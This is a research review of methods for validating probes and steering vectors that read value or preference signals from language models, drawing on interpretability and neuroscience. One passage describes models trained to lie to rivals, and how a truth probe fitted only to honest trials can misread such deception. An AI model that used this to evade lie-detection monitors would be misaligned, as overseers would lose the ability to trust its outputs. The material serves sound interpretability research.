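A better positive control would use a direction derived from choices. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers derived two of their three steering vectors from the risks that a related model, Gemma-2-9B, chose to take. If a vector made this way changed Gemma 3 4B's wagers at the same layer and token, and v still didn't, the failure would be due to v.

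### Why the best separator can steer badly

Even when steering works, the most accurate probe may not give the best direction for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* gave models contradictory instructions. For example, the developer's system prompt might require JSON, a data format, while the user asked for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of conflicts.

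The best probe predicted with 97 per cent accuracy which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow. Much of that accuracy came from the prompts. A classifier given only the conflicting instructions, their wording and which one came from the system prompt reached 80 per cent, because some conflicts nearly always end the same way.

Three standard ways of fitting a probe reached 81, 92 and 97 per cent but produced very different directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The direction that best separated the outcomes steered the model poorly, while steering with the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, raised compliance with the system prompt fourfold.

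The average of the four probes also raised compliance more than any separate probe did. At one strength, it raised compliance from 0.132 to 0.395, while the separate probes reached between 0.11 and 0.26. This may be because each probe has a part common to all the conflicts and a part specific to its own. Averaging the four keeps the common part and halves the specific parts if they are unrelated. But the average had no effect on two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. The experiment covered only one model and conflicts over format and style, so the results may not carry over to conflicts about values.

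Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can end up with a direction that the network doesn't use. They describe activations in terms of principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. A ridge probe fitted to n examples gives each component the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance.

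Suppose the target has variance 1. One component has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, which gives it a weight of 0.25. Another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, which gives it a weight of 10. The second component adds less to the probe's predictions because it hardly varies, but the probe points almost entirely along it, so steering mainly changes a component that the network may ignore. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.001, and the probe points almost entirely along the first component instead.

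Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They replaced the part of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the corresponding part for someone born in another decade, then checked whether the model's answer moved to that decade. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a suitable penalty, it fell to 7.1, although that probe fitted the birth years less closely. A direction trained to change the answer did only slightly better, at 6.4.

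Testing on held-out examples exposed the bad probe in Llama but not in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. In the small transformer, steering with the unpenalised probe had almost no effect, even though it predicted new cases about ten times as accurately as the penalised one. They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy.

The same mechanism might explain the result on instruction conflicts, because the method that separated the outcomes best also divides by the variance and applies almost no penalty. It can't explain Walsh and Barkett's null result, because they used a simple difference of averages, which doesn't divide by the variance.

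Good separation may help to predict which behaviours a researcher can steer, without showing which direction to use. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each from the average difference between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose two kinds of answer were further apart along the vector, and for those whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. Braun compared behaviours using one method, whereas the instruction study compared methods on one kind of behaviour.

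Braun also found that steering usually shifted the average in the intended direction but made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

### How a probe's score changes its meaning

A fixed probe always applies the same weights, but what its score indicates can depend on context. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which a model knows a secret bit and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival.

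Let t stand for the true bit and a for the answer the model is supposed to give, each coded as 1 or −1. Suppose a probe's score combines the two:

score = pt + qa

With an ally, a equals t, so the score is (p + q)t, and any probe with a positive p + q identifies the truth perfectly. With a rival, a equals −t, so the score is (p − q)t. A probe with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 still ranks true above false, but one with p = 0.2 and q = 0.8 ranks false above true. Both probes give the same scores in conversations with allies, so tests on those conversations can't distinguish them.

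Jayabahu found such a pair in Llama-3.1-8B. Both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080 on a measure where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. In Gemma-2-9B, after training that rewarded lying to rivals, a probe fitted to ally trials scored 0.006. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's score does not establish that the model had learned to hide the truth. Since the prompt stated the bit, the second probe may only have picked up a stored copy of it.

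Preference probes have the same weakness. In most ordinary prompts, the task a model favours is also the one a helpful assistant ought to favour, so a probe could track either. Researchers could tell which only when the two differ, as they might after training has changed the model's character. Gilg and colleagues' Assistant probe failed in Qwen after such training.

Fitting a probe to several contexts helps only with the differences that those contexts contain. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe in Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from false answers to yes-or-no questions. The first version of this probe and a similar probe for ethical answers both reversed their classifications when a prompt announced "opposite day" and showed the model giving wrong answers. The researchers therefore refitted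 the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included.

The improved probe still reversed during longer conversations. In one script, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while scores for general science questions hardly changed. Testing the probe with general questions, even during the conversation, would therefore have missed the reversal.

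Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 per cent to zero, but it still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly. The probe may therefore have stopped tracking the truth but kept tracking the answers the model would give in its current role. Other results support this reading. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched with the speaker. Science fiction stories, which were not presented as the model's own views, had much less effect.

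Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma just before it answered. In an empty context, a push along one direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely for questions about chakras. But in a conversation about consciousness, it still made "yes" more likely, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another. They tested only a few conversations, and the steering experiment used a different direction from the factuality probe. The factuality scores reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma but hardly changed in the 4-billion one, so a test on a small model could miss the problem.

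### Telling the failures apart

A readable signal can fail to explain a model's choices in three ways, which call for different remedies. The signal may be unused, so that the model's choices don't depend on it. It may be used but entangled, so that the probe's direction mixes the intended variable with others that also affect behaviour. Or it may be valid in only one context and mean something else outside it.

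| Failure | Editing the signal where the probe was fitted | Editing it in a new context | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable but unused | No more effect than random edits of the same size | No more effect than random edits | Refitting the probe by other methods doesn't help |
| Used but entangled | Choices change, along with unrelated behaviour | Depends on which part matters there | Splitting the direction shows that one part does most of the work |
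| Valid only in one context | Choices change as predicted | The effect disappears or reverses | A probe refitted in the new context works but points elsewhere |

A signal can be readable in a model without influencing its choices. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) provides evidence of this in a model that solves sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Many features of the puzzles were decodable, but deleting the probes' directions had about as much effect as deleting random ones, and much less than changing the model's whole internal state. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) shows that a statistically significant probe score doesn't establish that the model uses the signal. Among directions that predict when a model will abandon its answer, one with a score of 0.632 was clearly better than chance, but deleting it changed nothing. Deleting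 another, with a score of 0.778, reduced the changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points.

A deletion with no effect doesn't prove that a signal is unused, because the model may have a backup. Deleting the preference vector left Gemma's choices between tasks intact, even though adding the vector could reverse them. Researchers therefore need to add to the signal as well as remove it, and to vary the strength. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) checked its null results this way, comparing each change to the signal with random changes of the same size. The effect stayed flat as the changes grew, so it is unlikely that the changes were too weak.

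A model may use the direction that a probe reads, but that direction can be entangled with other features, so the researcher has to separate them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) deleted a direction for truth and changed a model's response to 18.1 per cent of statements. It then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find which features affected the responses. The features closest to the probe's direction were not the ones with the most effect. Deleting the 16 closest changed 6.8 per cent of responses, while deleting 16 that were both close to the direction and influential on the output changed 12.1 per cent.

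A probe may be valid in only one context. To test for this, the researcher has to compare the same probe and the same edit across contexts, then refit the probe in the new context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how much a model's truth direction rotates and changes length when a passage precedes a statement. A large rotation would explain why an old probe fails, but the researcher would still need to steer along the new direction to show that the model uses it.

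Walsh and Barkett's direction, v, doesn't yet fit any of these categories. A researcher could first check whether Gemma's wagers differ between the paper-loss and realised-loss versions of the same prompt. If they don't, the status of the loss is readable but unused in this task, and there is no effect for v to explain. If they do, the researcher could copy the layer-18 activations at every token from one version to the other. If the wager followed the copied activations, the information would be present at that layer, and v would be the wrong way to isolate it.

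## How should a value decoder or probe be validated?

As with Walsh and Barkett's direction, later tests of a value probe mean little when an earlier one is missing. Seven tests cover most of the errors that studies of brains and models have run into, and they work best in this order:

| Test | Error it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fix the target variable in advance | Calling whatever the probe predicts best "value" |
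| Compare with a null suited to the data | Mistaking drift or luck for a signal |
| Compare with baselines | Crediting the model with what the probe learned, or with what the words already contain |
| Test on new topics and contexts | Mistaking familiar subjects for favoured ones |
| Hold the content fixed while the preference changes | Mistaking description for evaluation |
| Intervene in both directions, with control directions | Mistaking an unused signal, or general disruption, for a cause of choice |
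| Look for other directions that do as well | Treating one of many possible readouts as the model's own |

### Fixing the target

"Value" can mean the reward an agent expects from an option, the chance that it will choose the option, or a utility fitted to many choices. A researcher who tries all three and reports the best is more likely to report a result that arose by chance. Before fitting anything, the researcher should write down the variable, the layer, the position in the text and the result that would count as failure.

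*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper asks researchers to state what behaviour they want to explain, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. It also warns against claims that don't match what was measured, such as reporting that a network computes a concept because the concept can be decoded from it.

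A probe's apparent validity can also depend on the token position where it is applied. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) fitted probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight language models, and compared the probes' scores with the models' own ratings of those states from 0 to 9. Where the two were significantly and positively related, a probe applied to the reply before the rating question explained about 2 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Applied to the token where the answer begins, it explained 13.6 per cent. The rating question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. A researcher who chose the position after seeing the results could argue either that the ratings track the state or that they don't.

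### A null suited to the data

A null is the result the same analysis would give if the activity were unrelated to value. For recordings or conversations that drift, the null has to preserve the serial correlation, as session permutation does. For separate prompts, shuffling the utilities among the tasks is usually enough, as long as related prompts stay together. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to classify answers as correct or incorrect. Their main dataset has right and wrong answers to each question, so they kept all the answers to a question together when they split the data into training and test sets.

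With B null runs, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A real score that beats all of 20 null runs has p = 1/21, or 0.048. Beating all of 100 gives 0.0099.

Each null run has to repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of layer. Suppose a researcher tests 40 layers at the 5 per cent level and reports the best one. If the layers were independent, at least one would pass by chance 87 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower and hard to calculate, but picking the best layer in every null run accounts for the selection without that calculation.

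### Baselines and control tasks

A probe that beats its null has found a real association, though the credit may belong to the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, an early language model whose activations predict a word's part of speech with 97 per cent accuracy. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as an adverb, for instance. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as

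selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could have memorised almost any labelling, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6 against 97.2) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

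*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind control tasks, that a network's activations can't encode random labels. Activations that identify each word contain enough information to look up its label, so a high control score may reflect the activations as much as the probe. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74 per cent on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests suggested the opposite.

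Control tasks assign random labels to items that recur, such as words, so they need some adjustment to work for preferences. If a researcher gave each of 6,000 tasks its own random utility, no probe could predict the utilities of unseen tasks, and the control would score zero regardless of the probe's capacity. The researcher has to assign the random labels instead to a feature that many tasks share.

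*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to test whether a probe relies only on position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

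A test of a preference probe could use topic instead of position. The researcher would shuffle the real utilities among tasks within each topic, such as cookery or mathematics. A probe that only recognises topics would predict the shuffled utilities as well as the real ones.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a probe has found a preference than one recent review suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But if a model dislikes difficult tasks, a probe that detects only their difficulty will beat both kinds of control.

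Probing an untrained network shows how well a probe can do using information already in the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, an early language model. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network scrambles the words without destroying the information in them, and words such as "awful" reveal much about a review's sentiment. Task descriptions also contain words associated with being liked, so a value probe's improvement over the random network is more informative than its raw score.

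The same paper suggests random rotations of the activations as an alternative that takes little computation. A researcher can't use these rotations to test the accuracy of an ordinary ridge probe, because a ridge probe refitted after a rotation makes exactly the same predictions, unless the researcher has rescaled the individual units.

Gilg and colleagues' text encoder controls for more of the content than an untrained network does. A closer control would be the same model before assistant training, which represents content similarly but has not yet acquired the assistant's preferences.

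### New topics and contexts

Holding out tasks at random tests a probe only on the kinds of task used to fit it. Cho and colleagues' probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on new questions from the dataset they were fitted to. Probes fitted to one dataset and applied to another scored between 0.39 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and a lower score means the probe rates wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

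Fitting the probes to several datasets together raised the scores back to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. A researcher who fits preference probes this way should still hold out one source of tasks, because a dataset used to fit a probe cannot be used to test whether the probe transfers.

A probe can fail in a new context even when the model still has the representation. Leask and Al Moubayed found that poor transfer from a base model to a fine-tuned one is sometimes partly due to a simple transformation of the activation space, such as a shift or a stretch. They express the probe's direction as a weighted sum of the base model's activations on as few as ten inputs, then rebuild it from the fine-tuned model's activations on the same inputs. Gilg and colleagues' Assistant probe failed in a version of Qwen fine-tuned to have a sadistic character.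 Rebuilding the probe this way could help show whether fine-tuning replaced the representation or moved it.

Content and preference remain correlated even when a probe is tested on new topics. Researchers can separate them by changing the model's persona, much as animal researchers use devaluation, and confirming from the model's choices that its preference changed.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a model does two kinds of task, creative and clerical, and prefers creative ones. The average utility is 1 for creative tasks and −1 for clerical tasks. Within each kind, utilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.75, because the model likes some poems and some spreadsheets more than others.

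A researcher fits a probe that, unknown to her, detects only whether a task is creative. It scores every creative task 1 and every clerical task −1. On 1,000 held-out tasks, its correlation with the utilities is 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.80. With shuffled utilities, the correlation is close to zero.

Next she fits a probe to a text encoder. The encoder separates creative from clerical tasks a little less cleanly than the model does, and its probe reaches 0.77. With 1,000 tasks and two such similar probes, the gap of 0.03 is more than five standard errors, far too large to be luck. It arises because the model's activations describe the task slightly better than the encoder does, but she wrongly concludes that they contain something beyond a description of the task.

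She then adds a prompt that gives the model a character who loves clerical work and finds creative work tedious. The model's choices confirm that its preference has reversed.

| Prompt | Task | Average utility | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Creative | 1 | 1 |
| Usual | Clerical | −1 | −1 |
| New character | Creative | −1 | 0.8 |
| New character | Clerical | 1 | −0.8 |

The scores have barely moved. Under the new prompt, their correlation with the utilities is −0.80, and over both prompts together it is 0.09.

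We can also use the table to estimate how much the probe responds to task content and how much to preference. We can write its score as ck + pv, where k is 1 for creative tasks and −1 for clerical ones, and v is 1 for the kind of task the model currently prefers and −1 for the other. Under the usual prompt, k and v are equal, so c + p = 1. Under the new prompt, they have opposite signs, so c − p = 0.8. This gives c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so nine-tenths of the weight is on content.

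She shouldn't conclude that the model has no representation of its preferences, since p isn't zero. She could refit the probe on tasks from both prompts, where content no longer predicts preference, and test it on a third character. She would also have found the problem earlier, with very little work, by testing the probe within one kind of task, because it gives every creative task the same score.

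### Removing what the probe reads

A probe that passes all these tests may still detect information the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by erasing information from BERT. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

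| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After | After random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could easily tell where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across six properties, the probes' accuracy was unrelated to how much BERT depended on the property. The random deletions are essential for interpreting the first row, because deleting 585 of BERT's 768 activation dimensions at random already did great damage.

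The null result for phrases depends on whether BERT is given the word it must predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, deleting phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for deleting random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when predicting a hidden word.

Deleting a property can also remove other properties that correlate with it. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted property back to BERT as an extra input and retrained the final step. If word prediction recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. Prediction recovered for most properties, but not fully for grammatical dependencies, for which they had deleted 738 directions.

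Gilg and colleagues' intervention was much milder because they deleted only one direction, the preference vector. A test in the style of Elazar and colleagues would keep deleting directions until no linear probe could predict the utilities. It would then check whether the model's choices became erratic and whether deleting random directions had the same effect.

A test of whether a model needs a direction has to measure the model's behaviour. Cho and colleagues erased the directions for correctness, found that their detector fell to chance, and called the directions necessary. This result shows that the detector needs them, since a linear detector can't work once its signal is gone. Their steering experiments address more directly whether the model needs them to answer questions.

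### Steering with controls

Raising and lowering a signal tests whether it can change behaviour, and the two interventions should have opposite effects. An intervention in only one direction might change choices just by disrupting the model.

Martorell and Bianchi steered each model in both directions along each probe, then showed the two replies to another language model in random order. This judge had to say, for example, which reply sounded happier. It was right between 63 and 97 per cent of the time, with a median of 82 per cent. An external judge is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. For preferences, it is even better to check which task the model goes on to do.

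Steering also changed the models' ratings of their own states in the expected direction for 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The two smallest Llama models were then steered with 20 random directions of the same length, and only four of their eight probes had a larger effect than all 20. The steering result alone is therefore weak evidence that a probe's direction is special.

The ratings weren't specific to the right state either. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in 9 of the 32 combinations, and choosing among the four probes at random would give about eight. A comparison with shuffled probes did find a slightly stronger association with the right one. For a value probe, the equivalent check is whether steering changes preferences more than it changes agreement, cheerfulness or reply length.

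Cho and colleagues added a second control, a random direction with any component along the probe's direction removed. Removing that component makes little difference, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the probe's already. Both controls are also rather easy to beat, because a network's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly misses the ones with the most variation. A harder control would be a probe of the same length for something unrelated to value, such as how formal the task description is.

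### Interventions that open a new path

Even a well-controlled intervention can mislead, by making the model use a route that normally lies idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It copies its input x into three hidden units as (x, 0, x) and calculates its output as

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

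The output equals the input, and the information travels through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in the activity that an input of 5 would produce, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In normal use this direction carries nothing to the output, yet the result is what one would expect if it carried the input, because the intervention transfers variation in h₁ to h₂ and activates h₂.

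Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. They measured how much each edit reduced the model's lead for the right name. Copying one direction in a middle layer reduced it by 47 per cent. When they took out the part of that direction with no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Copying the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the lead slightly.

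Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good directions also fail the check for disconnected parts. In the toy network, copying h₃ from an input of 5 correctly gives an output of 5, but the same edit gives 1.8 once the disconnected part is removed. They add that the edit in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of the network contribute to the answer, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

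Wu and colleagues are right that the check gives false alarms. The comparison with the whole layer is more convincing, because a layer that carried the information should have an effect when all of it is copied. Wu and colleagues would call the result a discovery about the network's hidden structure rather than an illusion. Under either description, the direction doesn't explain what GPT-2 does without intervention.

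Steering is at least as vulnerable to this problem, because a vector can be added along a direction in which the model's activations don't naturally vary. A researcher can reduce the risk by keeping each steering shift within the range that ordinary prompts produce, and by copying activations from a prompt where the model favours a task to one where it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues consider edits to the residual stream, where Gilg and colleagues steered, less prone to such illusions than edits inside a layer.

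### Rival directions

Even if one direction passes, others may pass too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies an input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher deletes either copy, the network still works perfectly through the other. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" therefore fit the deletions equally well, and since they are equally simple, preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help.

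Setting one copy at a time shows that the network uses both. With an input of 0, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, which couldn't happen if the network used only B. Setting B to 1 also makes the output 1, so the network doesn't use only A either.

Value signals may also come in several copies, as Gilg and colleagues' second direction suggests. The next step would be to steer with that direction and the preference vector, separately and together, using pushes of the same length. If the two directions work equally well, the researcher should report both, not just the one she found first. Cho and colleagues' signal for correctness also spans several dimensions, between two and eight in every model. They don't claim to know what any single dimension represents, because rotating the axes within such a space leaves its predictions unchanged.

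### Systems whose workings are known

The validation tests also need testing, ideally on a system where the right answer is known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip running three video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that stopped only one of the games. Engineers know that those transistors perform simple arithmetic and logic that isn't specific to any game, but in a brain the same result might have suggested a region specialised for that game.

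For preferences, the nearest thing to a known answer is the reward a developer used in training. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a published list that rates words from −4 to 4, so the researchers knew each word's reward. They tried to recover the ratings from the models' activations.

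| Model | Rank correlation with the true ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 |

This correlation (Kendall's tau) is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Even in the best result, 0.093, the probe ordered only about 55 per cent of pairs correctly.

The study also reports far better figures, but they come from probes that were not trained on the true feedback. These probes gave between 76 and 92 per cent of words the right sign, and in models trained to be helpful or toxic, they told positive from negative examples with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. Their labels were distances between the activations for an example and for a neutral version of it, with a plus or minus sign depending on whether the researchers had made the example positive or negative. The labels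 therefore already included the sign, which a text encoder could probably have learned too. For the word ratings, the study used an untrained regression as its baseline, but a comparison with each model before the reward training would have been more informative.

The weak correlations are also hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues treat the gap between the probe's estimates and the true feedback as a measure of what the model failed to learn, but a poor probe would produce the same gap. The known reward specifies what the developers wanted the model to learn, but the model may have learned something else.

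Reinforcement-learning agents offer a cleaner test because a researcher can build one agent with a value network and another without. The value network's output is a known estimate of expected reward, so a sound procedure should recover it from the first agent's activity and distinguish it from the agent's policy. A positive result in the second agent wouldn't necessarily be a false alarm, since a large network may come to represent expected reward without being trained to. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulated learner avoids this ambiguity because it cannot store action values, so any that an analysis finds must be false alarms.

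Experimenters can also use an agent with a separate value network to test their intervention methods. Many such agents use the value network only during training and choose actions with the policy network alone. A probe of the value network would then accurately decode a signal that is correctly labeled value, but steering that network in the trained agent should not change any of its choices. If an experimenter finds an effect on choice anyway, the intervention method is flawed.

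## Can evidence from brains validate a probe of a model?

None of the validation tests requires a comparison with a brain. Brain research could still support a value probe by providing a standard for the model to match, proving that value representations are possible, or suggesting tests. The evidence supports the last two uses much better than the first.

### Using a brain decoder on a model

A decoder fitted to 300 neurons in a monkey's OFC has 300 weights, one per neuron. Gemma-3-27B's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, and none corresponds to a particular neuron in the monkey. To use the decoder on the model, a researcher must first fit a mapping from the model's activations to predicted firing rates. She could collect the data for this by presenting the same offers to both, as pictures to the monkey and as descriptions to the model.

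Fitting a linear mapping from the model's activations to the neurons' responses can itself make the two appear to match. With 100 offers and 5,376 activation dimensions, an unpenalised mapping can reproduce any neural responses perfectly. The decoder would then give the same readings for the model as for the monkey, even if random numbers replaced the model's activations.

Testing on new offers exposes that error but not a second one. If the mapping predicts firing rates as Mx + c from activations x, and the decoder reads value from firing rates with weights w and a constant b, the combined reading is

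w·(Mx + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·x + (w·c + b)

This is an ordinary linear probe of the model, with weights Mᵀw. If the researcher fits the mapping by ridge regression with the same penalty for every neuron, she gets exactly the probe she would get by using the monkey's decoded values as labels, so the neurons contribute only those labels. A good result would mean that the model's activations contain information about what the monkey likes, just as Kirin's probe picked up information about what people like.

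The neural standard is also not fully settled. Human imaging studies find subjective value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whereas recordings in monkeys find it in the orbitofrontal cortex. Petracca (2022) notes in *The utility of goods or actions?* that these areas belong to different networks with little communication between them, and that researchers need more evidence before treating one as the counterpart of the other. It is therefore uncertain whether findings from monkeys apply to people, and even less certain that they apply to a transformer.

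Neuroscientists also disagree about what the OFC represents. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) describes two dominant theories. According to value theory, OFC neurons represent what options are worth. According to task state theory, they represent a map of the task, made up of the situations an animal can be in and the chances of moving from one to another. On this theory, value is only one component of the map.

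Lesion studies provide some evidence against both theories. Monkeys with OFC damage can still learn which objects bring food, which is surprising if the area stores values. In another task, monkeys with extensive OFC damage still kept track of a strategy that no cue revealed, a result that the task-state theory would not lead us to expect. So a researcher who found an OFC-like signal in a model would still have to work out whether to call it value.

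### What similarity scores measure

Most comparisons between networks and brains use a similarity score instead of a borrowed decoder. Researchers calculate a "brain score" by using regression to predict brain responses from a network's activations, then measuring the accuracy on held-out data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a significant result for a single model does little to constrain theory, so researchers have to compare many models. Most brain scores so far are for language and vision, but a score for value would have the same problem.

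One influential study compared 43 language models with three sets of brain data. In one set, GPT2-XL explained all the variance that could be explained given the noise, and the researchers took this as evidence that the brain may be optimised to predict the next word. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data, concentrating on scans of people reading short passages, with one scan after each sentence.

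Earlier studies had assigned sentences at random to fitting or testing, so sentences from the same passage were often in both sets. Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that contained no language. It gave each passage its own pattern and made neighbouring sentences in a passage similar. With random assignment, this feature predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did, and it accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 per cent in the other. Slow drift causes the same error in studies of value neurons.

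Keeping whole passages together removed that problem and almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. An untrained copy of the network still predicted the scans. Some researchers had attributed this result to a brain-like architecture, but sentence length and position in the passage explained all of the untrained copy's score. For the trained network, those two features and a fixed vector for each word explained most of the score, while meaning in context and sentence structure added a little.

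According to *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a model that beats a simple baseline contains information that helps predict brain activity. Researchers can claim an advantage for that particular model only if it also beats controls matched for timing, word order and capacity.

The single-author preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied controls of this kind, comparing language-model features with rivals such as random features of the same size and the same features shifted in time. The model beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but it never passed once the strongest control was included. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive score, so these data may have been poorly suited to finding a match.

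Jia also checked whether the tests could produce a positive result. In one dataset, response profiles from repeated recordings matched each other. In another, profiles from different people did not pass the equivalent test, so a language model's failure on that test in the same dataset means little.

Even a high score may fail to identify the mechanism. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested regression scores on artificial vision networks of known design instead of brains. For most layers, the score picked out the right design from six candidates, but for several it favoured the wrong one. It matched some activity from ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to a network that has them. The same result from an unknown brain would have led a researcher to infer feedback loops that weren't there. With real recordings from monkeys, very different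 networks got nearly equal scores in three of the four visual areas tested.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose a better comparison in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They first find the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's. They then use only that kind of mapping between a model and an animal, in both directions, as they would between two animals. Both directions matter because a large network might contain everything in a monkey's OFC along with much else. The network's activity would then predict the monkey's well, but the monkey's would predict little of the network's.

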